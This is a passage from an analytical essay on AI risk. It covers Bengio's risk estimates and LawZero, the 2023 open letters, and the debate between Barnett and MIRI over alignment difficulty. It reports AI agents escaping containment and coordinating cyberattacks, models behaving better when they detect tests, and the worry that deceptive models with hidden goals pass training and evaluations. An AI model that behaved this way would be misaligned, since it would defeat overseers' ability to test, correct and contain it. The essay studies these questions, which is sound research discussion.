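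Some invented values show how differently the date and the difficulty affect the risk. If A is 30%, B 50%, C 40% and D 50%, the middle part is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6, or 70%, and the risk is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 10.5%. Doubling A to 60% doubles the risk to 21%. Doubling C to 80% raises it only to 13.5%, because deliberate misuse was already likely enough to cause much of the harm. If C fell to zero, the risk would still be 7.5%.

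C also depends on more than how difficult alignment is. It could be high even if alignment is fairly easy, because one careless person is enough, or low if alignment is unsolved but nobody builds agents. Bengio estimated that restricting access to such AI by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the risk by almost the same factor. That reduction would come through B and C, without any progress on alignment.

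### LawZero and the return of hope

In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build safe AI, with $30 million in funding, according to Fortune (2025). Its main project, which he calls Scientist AI, develops the idea of a system without goals.

Language models are usually trained first to imitate human writing and then with reinforcement learning. Bengio thinks both stages give them goals that nobody chose. Imitation can pass on human drives such as self-preservation. Reinforcement learning can encourage a system to seek control, for the reason Hinton gave, or to cheat to collect the reward.

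Scientist AI would instead be a predictor that takes a statement from a user and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero would train it on much the same text as other models, but with labels. If a web page says that the Earth is flat, the training data records only that somebody said so. A much smaller set of statements, such as proved theorems and the outputs of computer programs, is labeled as fact. The network has to find the explanations that best account for all of this data. To explain why somebody called the Earth flat, it must also estimate the probability that the Earth is flat. Users can later ask questions with the factual label to get the system's estimate of what is true, which may differ from what a person would say.

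The training rewards the predictor for explaining past data and never for the effects of its answers. Bengio compares it to a climate model, which has no goal for what people do with its forecasts. The predictor would first act as a guardrail for other companies' agents, estimating the chance that a proposed action will cause harm and blocking the action if the chance is too high. Later, Bengio hopes to build an agent from the predictor by asking which action is most likely to achieve a user's goal safely. In 2023 he worried that anyone could turn an oracle into a dangerous agent, but he now believes he can turn one into an agent himself and keep the mathematical guarantees.

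In January 2026 Bengio said his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year (Goldman, 2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*). Three years earlier he had felt desperate and had "no notion" of how to fix the problem. Now he was very confident that people could build AI without hidden goals. He told 80,000 Hours in April that the change came mostly from about eight months of mathematical work on the conditions under which the system would be vanishingly unlikely to do serious harm of its own accord. He also said the approach was close to current designs and would not take a decade.

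Bengio had therefore lowered his estimate of how much work alignment needs, at least by this route. He had already proposed the basic idea in the FAQ, where he described a tool with no goals of its own that would try to understand the world and answer questions truthfully, and called it an open research problem. By 2026 he was much more confident that somebody could build it.

The support for that confidence was still mostly theoretical in April. The guarantees apply only if developers train a model from scratch in the prescribed way rather than fine-tune an existing one, and training from scratch is expensive at full scale. LawZero planned to test whether small models trained by its method were more honest than ordinary ones and just as capable. By July it had a formal safety case for the guardrail, according to Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another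 AI* (2026).

Two readers of 80000_Hours' forum post *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (2026) doubted that an honest predictor would be enough. Linch argued that an army whose AI answers questions about where to aim would lose to an army whose AI simply shoots, and was unsure how an agent could compete without reinforcement learning. Michael Dickens expected many people to ask Scientist AI how to build superintelligence without asking whether that was safe. He thought the plan would be more promising after a global ban on superintelligence. Most of these objections concern competition and human conduct, and would hold even if the predictor worked as designed. Bengio agrees that a technical solution is insufficient without international agreements.

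His hope also applied only to the risk of losing control of AI, not to the total risk. In April he said that a worldwide dictatorship by people in control of AI was probably more likely than a loss of control to the AI itself, because he now saw a way to avoid losing control. The interviewer recalled that Bengio had given a p(doom) of 20% in 2023 and asked whether it had changed. Bengio declined to give a number, saying nobody had the data to calculate one.

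Bengio became hopeful without giving any sign that he expected human-level AI to arrive later. In October 2025 he predicted major risks within 5 to 10 years, possibly sooner, though that forecast was about when harm might begin, not when human-level AI would arrive. In April he wanted to release a rough guardrail early because "we don't know how much time we have", and releasing it might gain some. In the Transformer piece in October 2026 he wrote that he had never been more confident of a path to AI under human control, and that LawZero lacked time and people. By then Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million to its work. He did not update his 2023 range in any of these statements, so it is unclear whether he expected human-level AI even sooner.

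Meanwhile, he was pessimistic about the large companies' approach. He described their attempts to correct bad behaviour after training as a game of cat and mouse in which the mouse was growing, though he acknowledged that nobody could be sure they would fail. The most advanced models could tell when they were being tested and behaved better because of it, which made a safe model harder to recognise. In September 2026, after agents had escaped containment and coordinated cyberattacks, Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* traced such behaviour to imitation and reinforcement learning. He warned that it could get worse as models become more capable unless developers change how they train them. This was a judgement about how hard control is to achieve by a particular method, whereas his 2023 discovery was that control was unsolved.

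Headlines made the two judgements look like changes of mood. In January, the headline of Goldman's article announced a fix for AI's biggest risks and more optimism about humanity's future, although the article explained that Bengio did not think a technical fix was sufficient. In September, The Korea Times ran an interview by the news agency AFP under the headline *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). That warning was about the autonomous agents that companies were already building, and three weeks later Bengio said he was more confident than ever in LawZero's alternative.

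## The open letters of 2023 and the reasons people signed them

Bengio signed two public warnings about AI in the spring of 2023, and Hinton signed the later one. Both explained their reasons elsewhere. Most of the thousands of other signers did not, so the wording of the warnings was almost the only public evidence of why they signed.

The longer letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology. It asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree quickly. The institute's page now lists 31,810 signatures. The table sorts the letter's main passages by subject.

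| Passage | Subject |
|---|---|
| Labs are in an "out-of-control race" to build ever more powerful digital minds | Speed |
| Nobody, including their creators, can "understand, predict, or reliably control" these minds | Control |
| AI systems are "now becoming human-competitive at general tasks" | Nearness |
| Machines could spread propaganda and take all the jobs | Neither |
| Nonhuman minds might "eventually" outsmart and replace people | Capability, with no date |
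| Society might lose control of its civilization | Control |
| Unelected tech leaders must not make these decisions | Neither |
| Labs should pause for at least six months | Speed |
| Labs should make their systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and more interpretable and aligned | Control and alignment |
| Governments should fund technical safety research | Control and alignment |
| Governments should set up regulators, watermarking and liability rules | Neither |

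The passages on speed are about how fast companies are moving, and companies can move fast even if AGI is decades away. The closest thing to a date for AGI is the remark about human-competitive systems, but that remark describes AI that already existed.

The letter's passages on control also describe the present. If nobody can reliably control today's systems, the problem is unsolved, as Bengio found that spring, but the remaining work could be small or enormous. The length of the proposed six-month pause doesn't indicate how much work remains. Nine days after the letter, the Future of Life Institute acknowledged in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that its proposals for governing AI would take longer than six months.

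The letter also says that planning has fallen behind AI progress. A person could agree because very capable AI seemed close, because preparing for it seemed like a huge job, or both. A signature cannot show that anyone had changed their mind, because the text does not compare signers' opinions with their earlier ones.

In the FAQ, the institute wrote that it assumed AGI was possible and would come "sooner than many expected", but said it was fine for readers to think AGI was hype. Its staff wrote the letter in consultation with Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits. The other signers first saw it when the institute asked them to sign, and the institute acknowledged that not all of them fully agreed with it.

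Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the institute, was more explicit six months later. *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023) quotes him as saying that AI had progressed much faster than many people expected and that leading researchers had moved their timelines from decades to a year or two. He traced the worry about losing control to an argument Alan Turing made in 1951, which people had set aside because they thought they had decades to deal with it. Like Hinton and Bengio, Tegmark was describing a change in timelines that made an old problem urgent. He used "AGI" loosely, though, at one point implying that GPT-4 was already a form of it and at another citing a forecast that it would arrive in 2026.

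### Twenty-two words about extinction

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released the *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. Its signers agree, in a single sentence of 22 words, that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement doesn't mention how fast AI is advancing, how near the danger is, control or alignment, so it covers extinction that could come from a system that escapes control or from a person who uses an obedient system to make a weapon.

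The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk was open both to someone who expected very capable AI in 60 years and thought alignment almost hopeless, and to someone who expected such AI in five years and put the chance of catastrophe at 2%. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) mentions "advanced, future AI systems" without giving a date. In it, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, argued that it was not too early to put safeguards in place, which is a reason to act even if the danger is distant.

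The signers disagreed about whether AI could cause extinction. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, the week he signed, that he did not think it could. He had read the statement he signed as ranking AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as a risk to take seriously without panicking, and the headlines surprised him.

Many signers may also have held their views for years. Hendrycks told Kevin Roose of The New York Times that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced concerns only in private. Tegmark said that the pause letter was meant to help people who already felt anxious but feared that others would call them Luddites. If the organisers are right, part of the apparent rise in alarm in 2023 came from people's greater willingness to speak publicly.

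### What the signers told two students

In *Why They're Worried* (2023), Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked early signers of the pause letter why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred signers with public addresses and nearly every early signer with a link to MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions, a response rate of about 26%. They spoke to 21 signers, and others filled in one of two questionnaires. The interviewees read and approved what the paper reported about them.

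The people Struckman and Kupiec heard from all thought that companies were developing AI too fast, but they agreed on little else. Struckman and Kupiec give no exact count of those who shared the letter's fear of extinction, but they describe them as "a few" and report that a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes in parts of the letter. Hardly anyone had much hope of a six-month pause either. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, disagreed with almost every line of the letter, and Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong.

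Some signed anyway because they hoped to give cautious companies an excuse to slow down. Others wanted to alert regulators or get the public to pay attention. Their worries included misinformation, fraud, weapons, lost jobs, people's emotional attachment to chatbots, and the power of a handful of companies.

Few of these worries depend on when AGI will arrive. Samuel Tenka, a doctoral student at MIT, said AI was nowhere near human cognition but only had to be good enough in many jobs. He felt "vaguely threatened" as someone who writes and does mathematics. Vardi declined to say whether doomsday was coming and wanted to deal with present dangers.

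Several signers worried about control. Alessandro Saffiotti, a computer scientist at Örebro University in Sweden, said that people were building systems too complex for them to understand and control. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, pointed out that people can't know beforehand what it will look like if a system achieves exactly the objective it was given. He took the point from the mathematician Norbert Wiener and had already discussed it in his textbook, so his concern predates ChatGPT. Barto later signed the extinction statement.

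Barto also complained that AI companies ignored ordinary engineering practice, since no civil engineer would try out a new kind of bridge on the public. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, called the companies' approach "bad engineering". People can object to an untested bridge without thinking that safe bridges are hard to build, so this complaint shows little about how difficult the signers thought alignment was.

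James Koppel, who trains software engineers, was among the few mainly worried about extinction. He argued that people should not build powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity. Someone with that view can oppose systems more powerful than GPT-4 while believing that alignment will very probably succeed, because they consider even a small risk of extinction too high.

The questionnaires asked about timelines and alignment only indirectly. One item asked how strongly signers agreed that AGI was likely within a lifetime, and another asked whether unintentionally misaligned AI was a greater concern than malicious use. Someone who expected AGI in 5 years and someone who expected it in 50 could both agree strongly with the first item. On the second, signers could rank misalignment lower because criminals worried them more, even if they thought alignment was hard. Neither item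 asked whether the signer's opinion had changed.

The study has 37 contributions, many from people at or near MIT, so it can't establish what share of all signers held any particular view. People who felt the public had misread their signature may also have been more eager to reply, which would exaggerate the disagreement. The study does show that people could sign the letter while holding almost any view on AI timelines and the difficulty of alignment.

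### Why the organisers kept the wording loose

Hendrycks told Roose that he had kept the statement short to unite experts who might disagree about particular risks and remedies, and that a menu of 30 proposals would have diluted the message. Another purpose, given in the preamble, was to create common knowledge of how many experts take the most severe risks seriously. A researcher who worries in private may stay quiet because colleagues seem unconcerned. Seeing hundreds of signatures corrects that impression, even if the signers have different reasons.

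Brevity may have helped the shorter text attract signatories. Meyer (2023) noted that many leading figures who had not signed the pause letter signed the shorter text, including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. However, the two texts also asked for different things. Altman could endorse a global priority without stopping any of his company's work, whereas the pause letter asked labs like his to halt their largest training runs.

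The press reported the signatures as a single opinion. Michael Vincent told Australian readers in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* that the biggest creators of AI were "screaming in unison". The Center for AI Safety had encouraged this with a press release whose headline put the risk of extinction from AI "on scale with nuclear war". The signers had agreed only that the risk deserved priority alongside nuclear war, which they could believe without thinking the two equally likely.

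Later campaigns left similar gaps. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public supported it. The statement's summary doesn't indicate how soon superintelligence might come or how hard that safety condition would be to meet.

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI labs signed a letter that does mention timelines. According to the text reproduced by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research". The sentence attributes that belief to the companies, so an employee who doubted it could still sign. Fortune (2026) reported that the signers wanted the US government to support international work on tools for pacing AI development. One observer told the magazine that the consensus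 was striking. Another, who had talked to many signers, said they did not want a pause.

### A company text that kept the two judgements apart

Two weeks before the pause letter, the AI company Anthropic published its own account of the risk, *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It covers the pace of progress and the difficulty of alignment in separate sections.

Anthropic expected AI to have an enormous impact, "perhaps in the coming decade". It based this on scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably as developers make them larger and train them on more data. The computation used to train the largest models had been growing tenfold a year. In 2019 Anthropic's future founders had thought that several obstacles, including logical reasoning and long-term memory, might stop progress. Models had since overcome some of these, including logical reasoning, and most people at the company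 had become more convinced that rapid progress would continue.

Anthropic reported no such change in how difficult it expected alignment to be. It thought making advanced AI safe could be anything from very easy to impossible, and it divided that range into three scenarios. In the optimistic scenario, existing methods are largely sufficient. These include reinforcement learning from human feedback and Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to judge answers against written principles. In the intermediate scenario, alignment takes a large scientific effort but can succeed. In the pessimistic scenario, alignment is essentially unsolvable, and nobody should build very advanced AI.

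A nearer date matters mainly in the intermediate scenario, because having less time does little harm if existing methods suffice, and having more doesn't help if alignment is impossible. Suppose a person gives the optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20%, with failure rates of 0%, 20% and 100%. Their risk given arrival is 0.5 × 20% + 0.2 × 100%, or 30%. If a nearer date raises the intermediate failure rate to 60%, the total becomes 50%. If the date stays the same but bad results move 20 points from the intermediate scenario to the pessimistic one, the total becomes 46%. The two totals are close, but the underlying probabilities and failure rates show whether the risk rose because of a shorter timeline or a harder problem.

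Anthropic acknowledged that the two judgements interact. It warned that rapid progress could disrupt society and set off races that make careful work harder. It also thought that some of the most serious safety problems might appear only in near-human-level systems, and that researchers could make little progress on them without such systems. If so, many of the years before those systems exist would add little to that progress, and a later arrival date would help less than it seems to. Anthropic also used this argument to justify building frontier models, which it presented as a difficult trade-off.

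The comparison with the open letters is somewhat unfair, since a company can explain its views at length and doesn't need thousands of outsiders to agree. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the extinction statement in May 2023, and readers could not have learned any of this from his signature alone.

Anthropic also warned that the most pessimistic scenarios for alignment might look like optimistic ones until very powerful AI exists, because a deceptive model could behave well in tests. If a model passed even very hard tests, alignment might be easy or might be failing undetected. Anthropic hoped to tell these cases apart through interpretability research, which tries to work out what a network is computing internally, but it expected this to be very difficult.

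## The dispute over whether GPT-4 made alignment look easier

GPT-4 usually did what its users meant, and it gave sensible answers to moral questions. During 2023 people began asking whether researchers who had called alignment extremely hard since well before ChatGPT should reconsider. They meant the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, particularly its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger. That October Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch, a group that studies trends in AI, argued that all three should probably revise their views. The debate that followed hardly touched on when advanced AI would arrive, so it is a useful example of disagreement about difficulty alone.

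### Knowing, specifying and caring

Much of the confusion came from three things that sound alike, which an old example of Yudkowsky's helps to separate. In it, your mother is trapped in a burning building, and you wish for her to get further from its centre. A machine that grants the wish literally might throw her out of the building, because the wish left out that you wanted her alive and unhurt.

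| | Meaning | In the burning building |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing | The AI can predict what people would judge good or bad | It can predict that you want your mother alive and unhurt |
| Specifying | People have an explicit instruction or scoring rule that ranks outcomes roughly as they would, and can give it to a machine | You can hand over a rule that ranks a safe rescue above a fatal fall |
| Caring | The AI chooses its actions because of those values, and goes on doing so in new situations | It carries her out safely, even if nobody is checking |

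Even if an AI knew what people value, they might still be unable to specify it, because the AI might lie or stay silent when asked. People could also train an AI with an excellent scoring rule and have it pick up some other aim. Researchers use the term "inner alignment" for the work of getting an AI to adopt the intended aim. The researcher David Dalrymple later claimed that models have learned what good means, but a model can learn that in more than one of these senses.

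### Barnett's argument

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) began by arguing that MIRI's researchers, writing before language models worked well, had treated specification as a hard problem in its own right. Soares wrote in 2016 that human preferences are complex and often contradictory, and that safely extracting them from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he used the scene from Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called the scene "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI. He said the first difficulty was that Mickey's objective left out many other things Mickey cared about.

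Barnett then argued that GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad ones almost as reliably as an average person, at least in text, and that it generally followed the intention behind an instruction. It also gave its judgements openly, so developers could ask a later model whether an outcome was good and use its answers as a rough "human value function", a rule that assigns a value to every outcome. Barnett concluded that specification was easier than MIRI had portrayed, though not completely solved. He did not expect AI systems of the near future to fail badly at filling a cauldron, and he offered to bet on how well they would judge outcomes.

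He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that MIRI had expected a superintelligence to misunderstand them. He called the second claim a caricature of MIRI's position.

How much such a finding should change an estimate of alignment's difficulty depends on how much of the problem was specification to begin with. Soares put the job of picking something worth optimizing for at less than 20% of alignment. Suppose a person expects alignment to take 40 years of work, 20% of it on specification. If GPT-4 means that part is completely done, 32 years remain. Someone who had thought specification was half of the work would go from 40 years to 20. The two could agree about everything GPT-4 does and still update by very different amounts. Much of the argument was about old essays, partly because people had to establish how much of the difficulty MIRI had placed in specification before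 they could decide how far it should update.

### The replies from MIRI

Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He wrote that getting something into an AI's predictive model is different from getting it into the AI's preferences, and that MIRI had always been talking about preferences. In his account, the complexity of human values matters because all of it has to end up in the AI's preferences, and nobody has a reliable way to put anything there.

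He compared GPT-4's moral judgement to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The bearings might be part of the machine if anybody could build one, but they are no reason to expect one. The comparison explains his view well but gives it little support, because physics rules out perpetual motion, while the two sides disagreed about whether developers can make an AI care.

Barnett answered that he had not made the claim Yudkowsky was rebutting. Another participant then tried to summarize the actual disagreement. According to this summary, MIRI thinks human values are a small target, so training is unlikely to hit them by chance. Barnett thinks GPT-4 makes the target easy to describe, because a programmer can tell a system to ask GPT what is good. Barnett accepted the summary as reasonably accurate.

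Bensinger objected that an instruction to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers is just as short, and nobody thinks it solves any of alignment. He wrote that GPT-4 would be major good news only if somebody could name a specific way to use it. His comparison leaves out scale, because a stranger on the phone cannot grade a million training examples. Anthropic was already using models in something like this way with Constitutional AI, which feeds a model's own judgements into training. Specification therefore has a practical use, but training a model on good judgements does not necessarily make it pursue what they describe.

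A commenter called gallabytes suggested a different use, which was to make AI systems reason in text that people can read. Yudkowsky partly agreed. He wrote that if language models ended up at the centre of advanced AI, that would be "a small update in favor of alignment success", because human sentences might then play an essential part in the system's thinking. But he also reported a "huge update" in the other direction, because AI was arriving through deep learning, whose systems are very opaque. Together, these updates made alignment look harder to him. Deep learning had dominated AI research for years before ChatGPT, however, so much of the larger update may predate GPT-4.

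Barnett also quoted an acknowledgement from MIRI's side that its researchers had not predicted language ability as good as GPT-4's so early, before AI could match people in general science. In 2010 Yudkowsky had endorsed the remark that controlling the Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Gallabytes took the early arrival of language ability as good news, because researchers would have systems that understand human concepts long before superintelligence. But someone who still believed the 2010 remark could take the same evidence as a sign that superintelligence was close, which would shorten their timeline without changing their view of alignment.

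### Whether training makes an AI care

Bensinger gave the clearest reason for thinking that it is harder to make an AI care about human values than to make it understand them. When an AI has false beliefs, he wrote, reality "bites back". A flaw in reasoning that stops it from understanding people will probably also make it worse at chemistry and economics, so almost any demanding task helps to correct the flaw. But being less moral doesn't make an AI worse at astrophysics, so on this argument good values don't develop automatically with general ability, and developers have to aim at them directly.

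A commenter called 1a3orn replied that developers can aim at them directly. Training corrects whatever developers choose to score, so if half of the examples reward doing the right thing, it penalises bad behaviour as much as bad physics. Bensinger accepted that training could apply some pressure like this. But an AI might want something unrelated, such as to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, and believe that doing what its programmers want will help it do so. It would score just as well as an AI that shares the programmers' goal, so training would not favour either one.

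1a3orn answered that scoring becomes finer as a system learns. A model that has learned never to lie can then learn the exceptions, much as a simulated robot stumbles before it walks cleanly. He also denied any general pull towards dangerous goals apart from what a particular training method rewards. His reply works well against the worry that an AI will learn a crude version of human values, but less well against the case of the AI that wants digits of pi, because that AI would pass the finer tests too.

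Another participant put the problem in terms of simplicity. Neural networks tend to settle on the simplest solution that fits their training, and a goal is simple if the network can pick it out briefly using concepts it already has. Suppose that each extra bit of description halves the chance that training produces a given goal. In a weak model, human values take 50 bits to pick out and some rival goal that fits the training equally well takes 40, so their relative odds are:

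human values : rival goal = 2⁻⁵⁰ : 2⁻⁴⁰ = 1 : 1,024

A stronger model understands everything better, so the description of human values shrinks to 20 bits and the rival's to 10. Human values are now much easier to pick out, but the gap is still 10 bits, so the odds are still 1 to 1,024. In this illustration, more knowledge improves the odds only if it shortens the description of human values by more than it shortens the rival's. The argument shows how an AI could know far more about values without becoming more likely to care about them, but nobody in the exchange had measured either length, so it doesn't show that this happens.

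Good answers also don't show what is going on inside a system. One critic of Barnett imagined a computer powerful enough to predict human replies by simulating the physics of the whole universe. It would answer moral questions at least as well as GPT-4, but it would contain no concept of human values that a developer could find and make its goal. GPT-4 plainly doesn't work like that, and the critic agreed that finding usable human concepts inside a real network would be relevant evidence. He still thought this evidence would be weak, because he expected AI to change in kind as it became more capable.

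Another participant asked how anyone knew that GPT-4 was only predicting human preferences and did not in some sense have them, and what observation could support such confidence. Vojta Kovarik, who sided with MIRI on what the original problem had been, thought that current models did care about people's preferences. For him the problem was to make powerful AI care robustly, so that it would still care when it was much more capable and under much more pressure. He said he would change his mind if models could resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, without extra filters.

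Soares also questioned the quality of the specification. He argued that a model can answer moral dilemmas as well as a person and still not identify anything safe for a superintelligence to pursue with all its power, because what people approve of when asked is not quite what they value. A system searching hard for approval would therefore find outcomes that look good but aren't. When Barnett asked for a prediction, Soares said that if a model trained only on pre-1990 text were asked what a superintelligence should do, he didn't expect it to invent the indirect answers researchers have since proposed, such as having the superintelligence work out what people would want if they knew more. He admitted that this tested the relevant ability only tangentially.

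Barnett thought this standard of moral judgement was too high, and Yudkowsky's own writing gave him good support. Yudkowsky had written that by alignment he meant only an AI that does not kill everyone, and that even this was beyond current techniques. Bensinger didn't think the dispute depended on the standard of moral judgement either. He would have been content with an AI that safely built the technology for scanning human brains and then shut itself down, which needs no advanced ethics.

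### What the exchange settled

Both sides agreed that a capable AI would know what people value, and Soares did not dispute that GPT-4 came close to ordinary people in moral judgement. Both were partly right about MIRI's earlier position. The passages Barnett collected do show MIRI presenting specification as difficult. But a 2017 MIRI research agenda, which he also quoted, warned that designers must not only build a system that can work out the intended goals but also make it pursue them. Anyone who had expected specification to be hard had reason to lower their estimate of how difficult that part of the problem was.

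The exchange did not settle how hard it is to make an AI care about human values. Barnett said he was uncertain whether inner alignment was difficult and thought "we lack strong evidence about its difficulty".

A year later, Barnett wrote that he had not changed his mind, but that careless wording had made the post easy to misread. Restating his point in terms of behaviour, he said that many people who wrote about AI safety around 2015 had imagined a system that follows a flawed goal to its literal extreme, whereas language models usually do what the user meant. He had already observed this about GPT-4 in the original post. This behaviour isn't strong evidence about more capable systems. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom had described how AI systems could get easier to direct as they improve, until one is strong enough to turn on its makers. If pessimists and optimists both expected good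 behaviour at this stage, seeing it gives neither group much reason to change its view.

Seth Herd, who reviewed the post for a forum's retrospective, called it extremely important but badly executed, and thought the discussion had made essentially no progress. Another reviewer said he had changed his mind. He wrote that in 2007 people thought only a superintelligence could extract human values in a convenient form, and that it would kill them first. He added that many people had changed their minds with GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, so some of the change credited to GPT-4 in 2023 had happened earlier.

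### The wider optimistic case

Barnett left open whether it is hard to make an AI care about human values. Quintin Pope, a doctoral student at Oregon State University, and Nora Belrose, an interpretability researcher, argued that it probably isn't.

In *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Pope (2023) responded point by point to a podcast interview. He believed that people form their values through a fairly simple process that works on much the same principles as deep learning, and he wanted to guide a similar process in AI. At one point he simply advised against rewarding AIs for bad actions. A reader objected that this assumes developers are trying to build an aligned system. Bensinger's argument about pi is a more serious problem for Pope's advice, because developers can withhold a reward only when they can see the bad action.

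Belrose added what she called the white box argument in September 2023, in *AI pause will likely backfire*. She argued that developers can read every weight in a neural network and calculate exactly which changes will produce the behaviour they want, whereas parents and teachers can influence a child's brain only from outside, through example, reward and punishment. Belrose also opposed a pause because it would force alignment researchers to test their ideas only on models no stronger than GPT-4. Anthropic had used a similar argument to justify building frontier models.

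She and Pope developed the argument in *AI is easy to control* (2023), which put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, Soares granted that having the weights was a reason for hope, but he saw "a huge gap" between having them and understanding them, and he thought the slow pace of interpretability research undermined the hope. Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might work if people built it more like a brain, suggested in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023) that people stop arguing about whether AI is a white box or a black box. He agreed that developers can inspect and adjust every weight, but said it could still take decades of work to explain why a model printed "apple" instead of "banana". He didn't think either fact alone should make anyone optimistic or pessimistic.

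The essay's most direct answer to the worry about hidden goals was that gradient descent, the procedure that repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce error, would remove them. Pope and Belrose argued that if an AI were secretly planning to kill people, the plan would take up circuitry that could be doing useful work, and training would dismantle it for reuse. Byrnes pointed out that a person can harbour a secret desire for years without the brain overwriting it. But he guessed that brains edit desires with a much cruder learning rule than gradient descent. If so, the example doesn't refute the argument as applied to language models, though it would matter if developers switched to systems that learn as people do. The argument also requires the hidden goal to increase error during training, and a goal that leads the system to perform well in training may increase it very little.

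Pope and Belrose found it encouraging that most people absorb the values of their culture, even though parents have such poor tools for instilling them. Byrnes attributed this mostly to drives that evolution built into the brain. He guessed that the part behind compassion would come to hundreds of lines of code, and nobody knows what they are. Pope and Belrose also argued that developers can experiment on a model, resetting its memory and repeating a test under identical conditions as often as they like. That works for a model whose weights stay fixed, but a system that keeps learning changes during the test.

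Byrnes thought that most of these arguments would no longer apply if future AI were trained very differently from language models. Belrose denied this, saying the arguments hold wherever developers use white-box optimization to align a system. Byrnes said he had no firm view about systems trained like today's, because he didn't expect them to become the most powerful kind.

He also rejected the 1% figure for a reason unrelated to technical difficulty. Even with an easy method available, he expected some people to build AI that puts some other goal above obedience, because they are ambitious, think it unethical to make servile minds, or are curious about what would happen. Carlsmith's separate premises about incentives and deployment were meant to address the same problem, and an estimate as low as 1% requires confidence about all of them.

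Pope's estimates are difficult to compare. In March 2023 he put the chance of doom at about 5%, the joint essay put the chance of extinction at 1%, and Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI* reports that he put "pure AI doom" at less than 1%. He may have become more optimistic, or the three terms may refer to different outcomes.

### Later evidence on whether values carry over

In the discussion of her article on the pause, Belrose wrote that internalizing a goal roughly means continuing to pursue it in new situations, so "goal-internalization is a generalization problem". This definition makes caring easier to study, because researchers can train a model in one kind of situation and test it in another. But they can't test every situation, and MIRI worries most about the one in which an AI could successfully take power.

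Experiments of this kind became more informative as models improved. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models in several ways and measured how they behaved in other situations. After a model was trained to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour fell to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas in which it had to act rather than advise. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about the constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

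Kutasov and colleagues also trained models directly on cases like those in the test. These models scored better on the test but did no better in separate audits. A developer who looked only at the test would have thought both experiments succeeded. The results support Belrose's view that trained values can carry over, at least from giving advice to acting. They also support the pessimists' warning that good behaviour in situations developers have trained for is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

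Unlike Barnett's evidence, these results bear on caring, because they concern what a model does in situations unlike its training. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, also cited measurements of newer models when he argued that alignment looked easier. But the models in the experiments were weaker than the people checking them, so the results can't show whether a superintelligence would keep the same values once nobody could correct it. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* is more hopeful about that case. It argues that an AI with strange motives might be reliable enough to refuse power, just as image classifiers can be reliable enough to use on unfamiliar pictures even though they make mistakes no person would. But it calls depending on this "extremely dangerous".

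In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the May results, which showed that some methods generalize much better than others. But it suggests that developers had not yet turned those successes into a dependable method, three years after Barnett found too little evidence to judge how hard alignment was.

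## Jan Leike: alignment looked easier while the time looked shorter

Jan Leike, a researcher at Anthropic, cited measurements of newer models as a sign that alignment looked easier. He was already hopeful when ChatGPT came out. He had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer, and he became head of alignment at OpenAI in 2021. On 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT's release, he explained why he was hopeful in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*.

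Most of Leike's evidence predated ChatGPT. A few years earlier, the most likely route to AGI had seemed to be agents trained from scratch in games, which would have known almost nothing about people. Developers would have had to write an objective for them and teach them what humans care about. Language models learn much of what humans care about from text, take instructions in ordinary language and, in his view, do not start out as agents with goals of their own.

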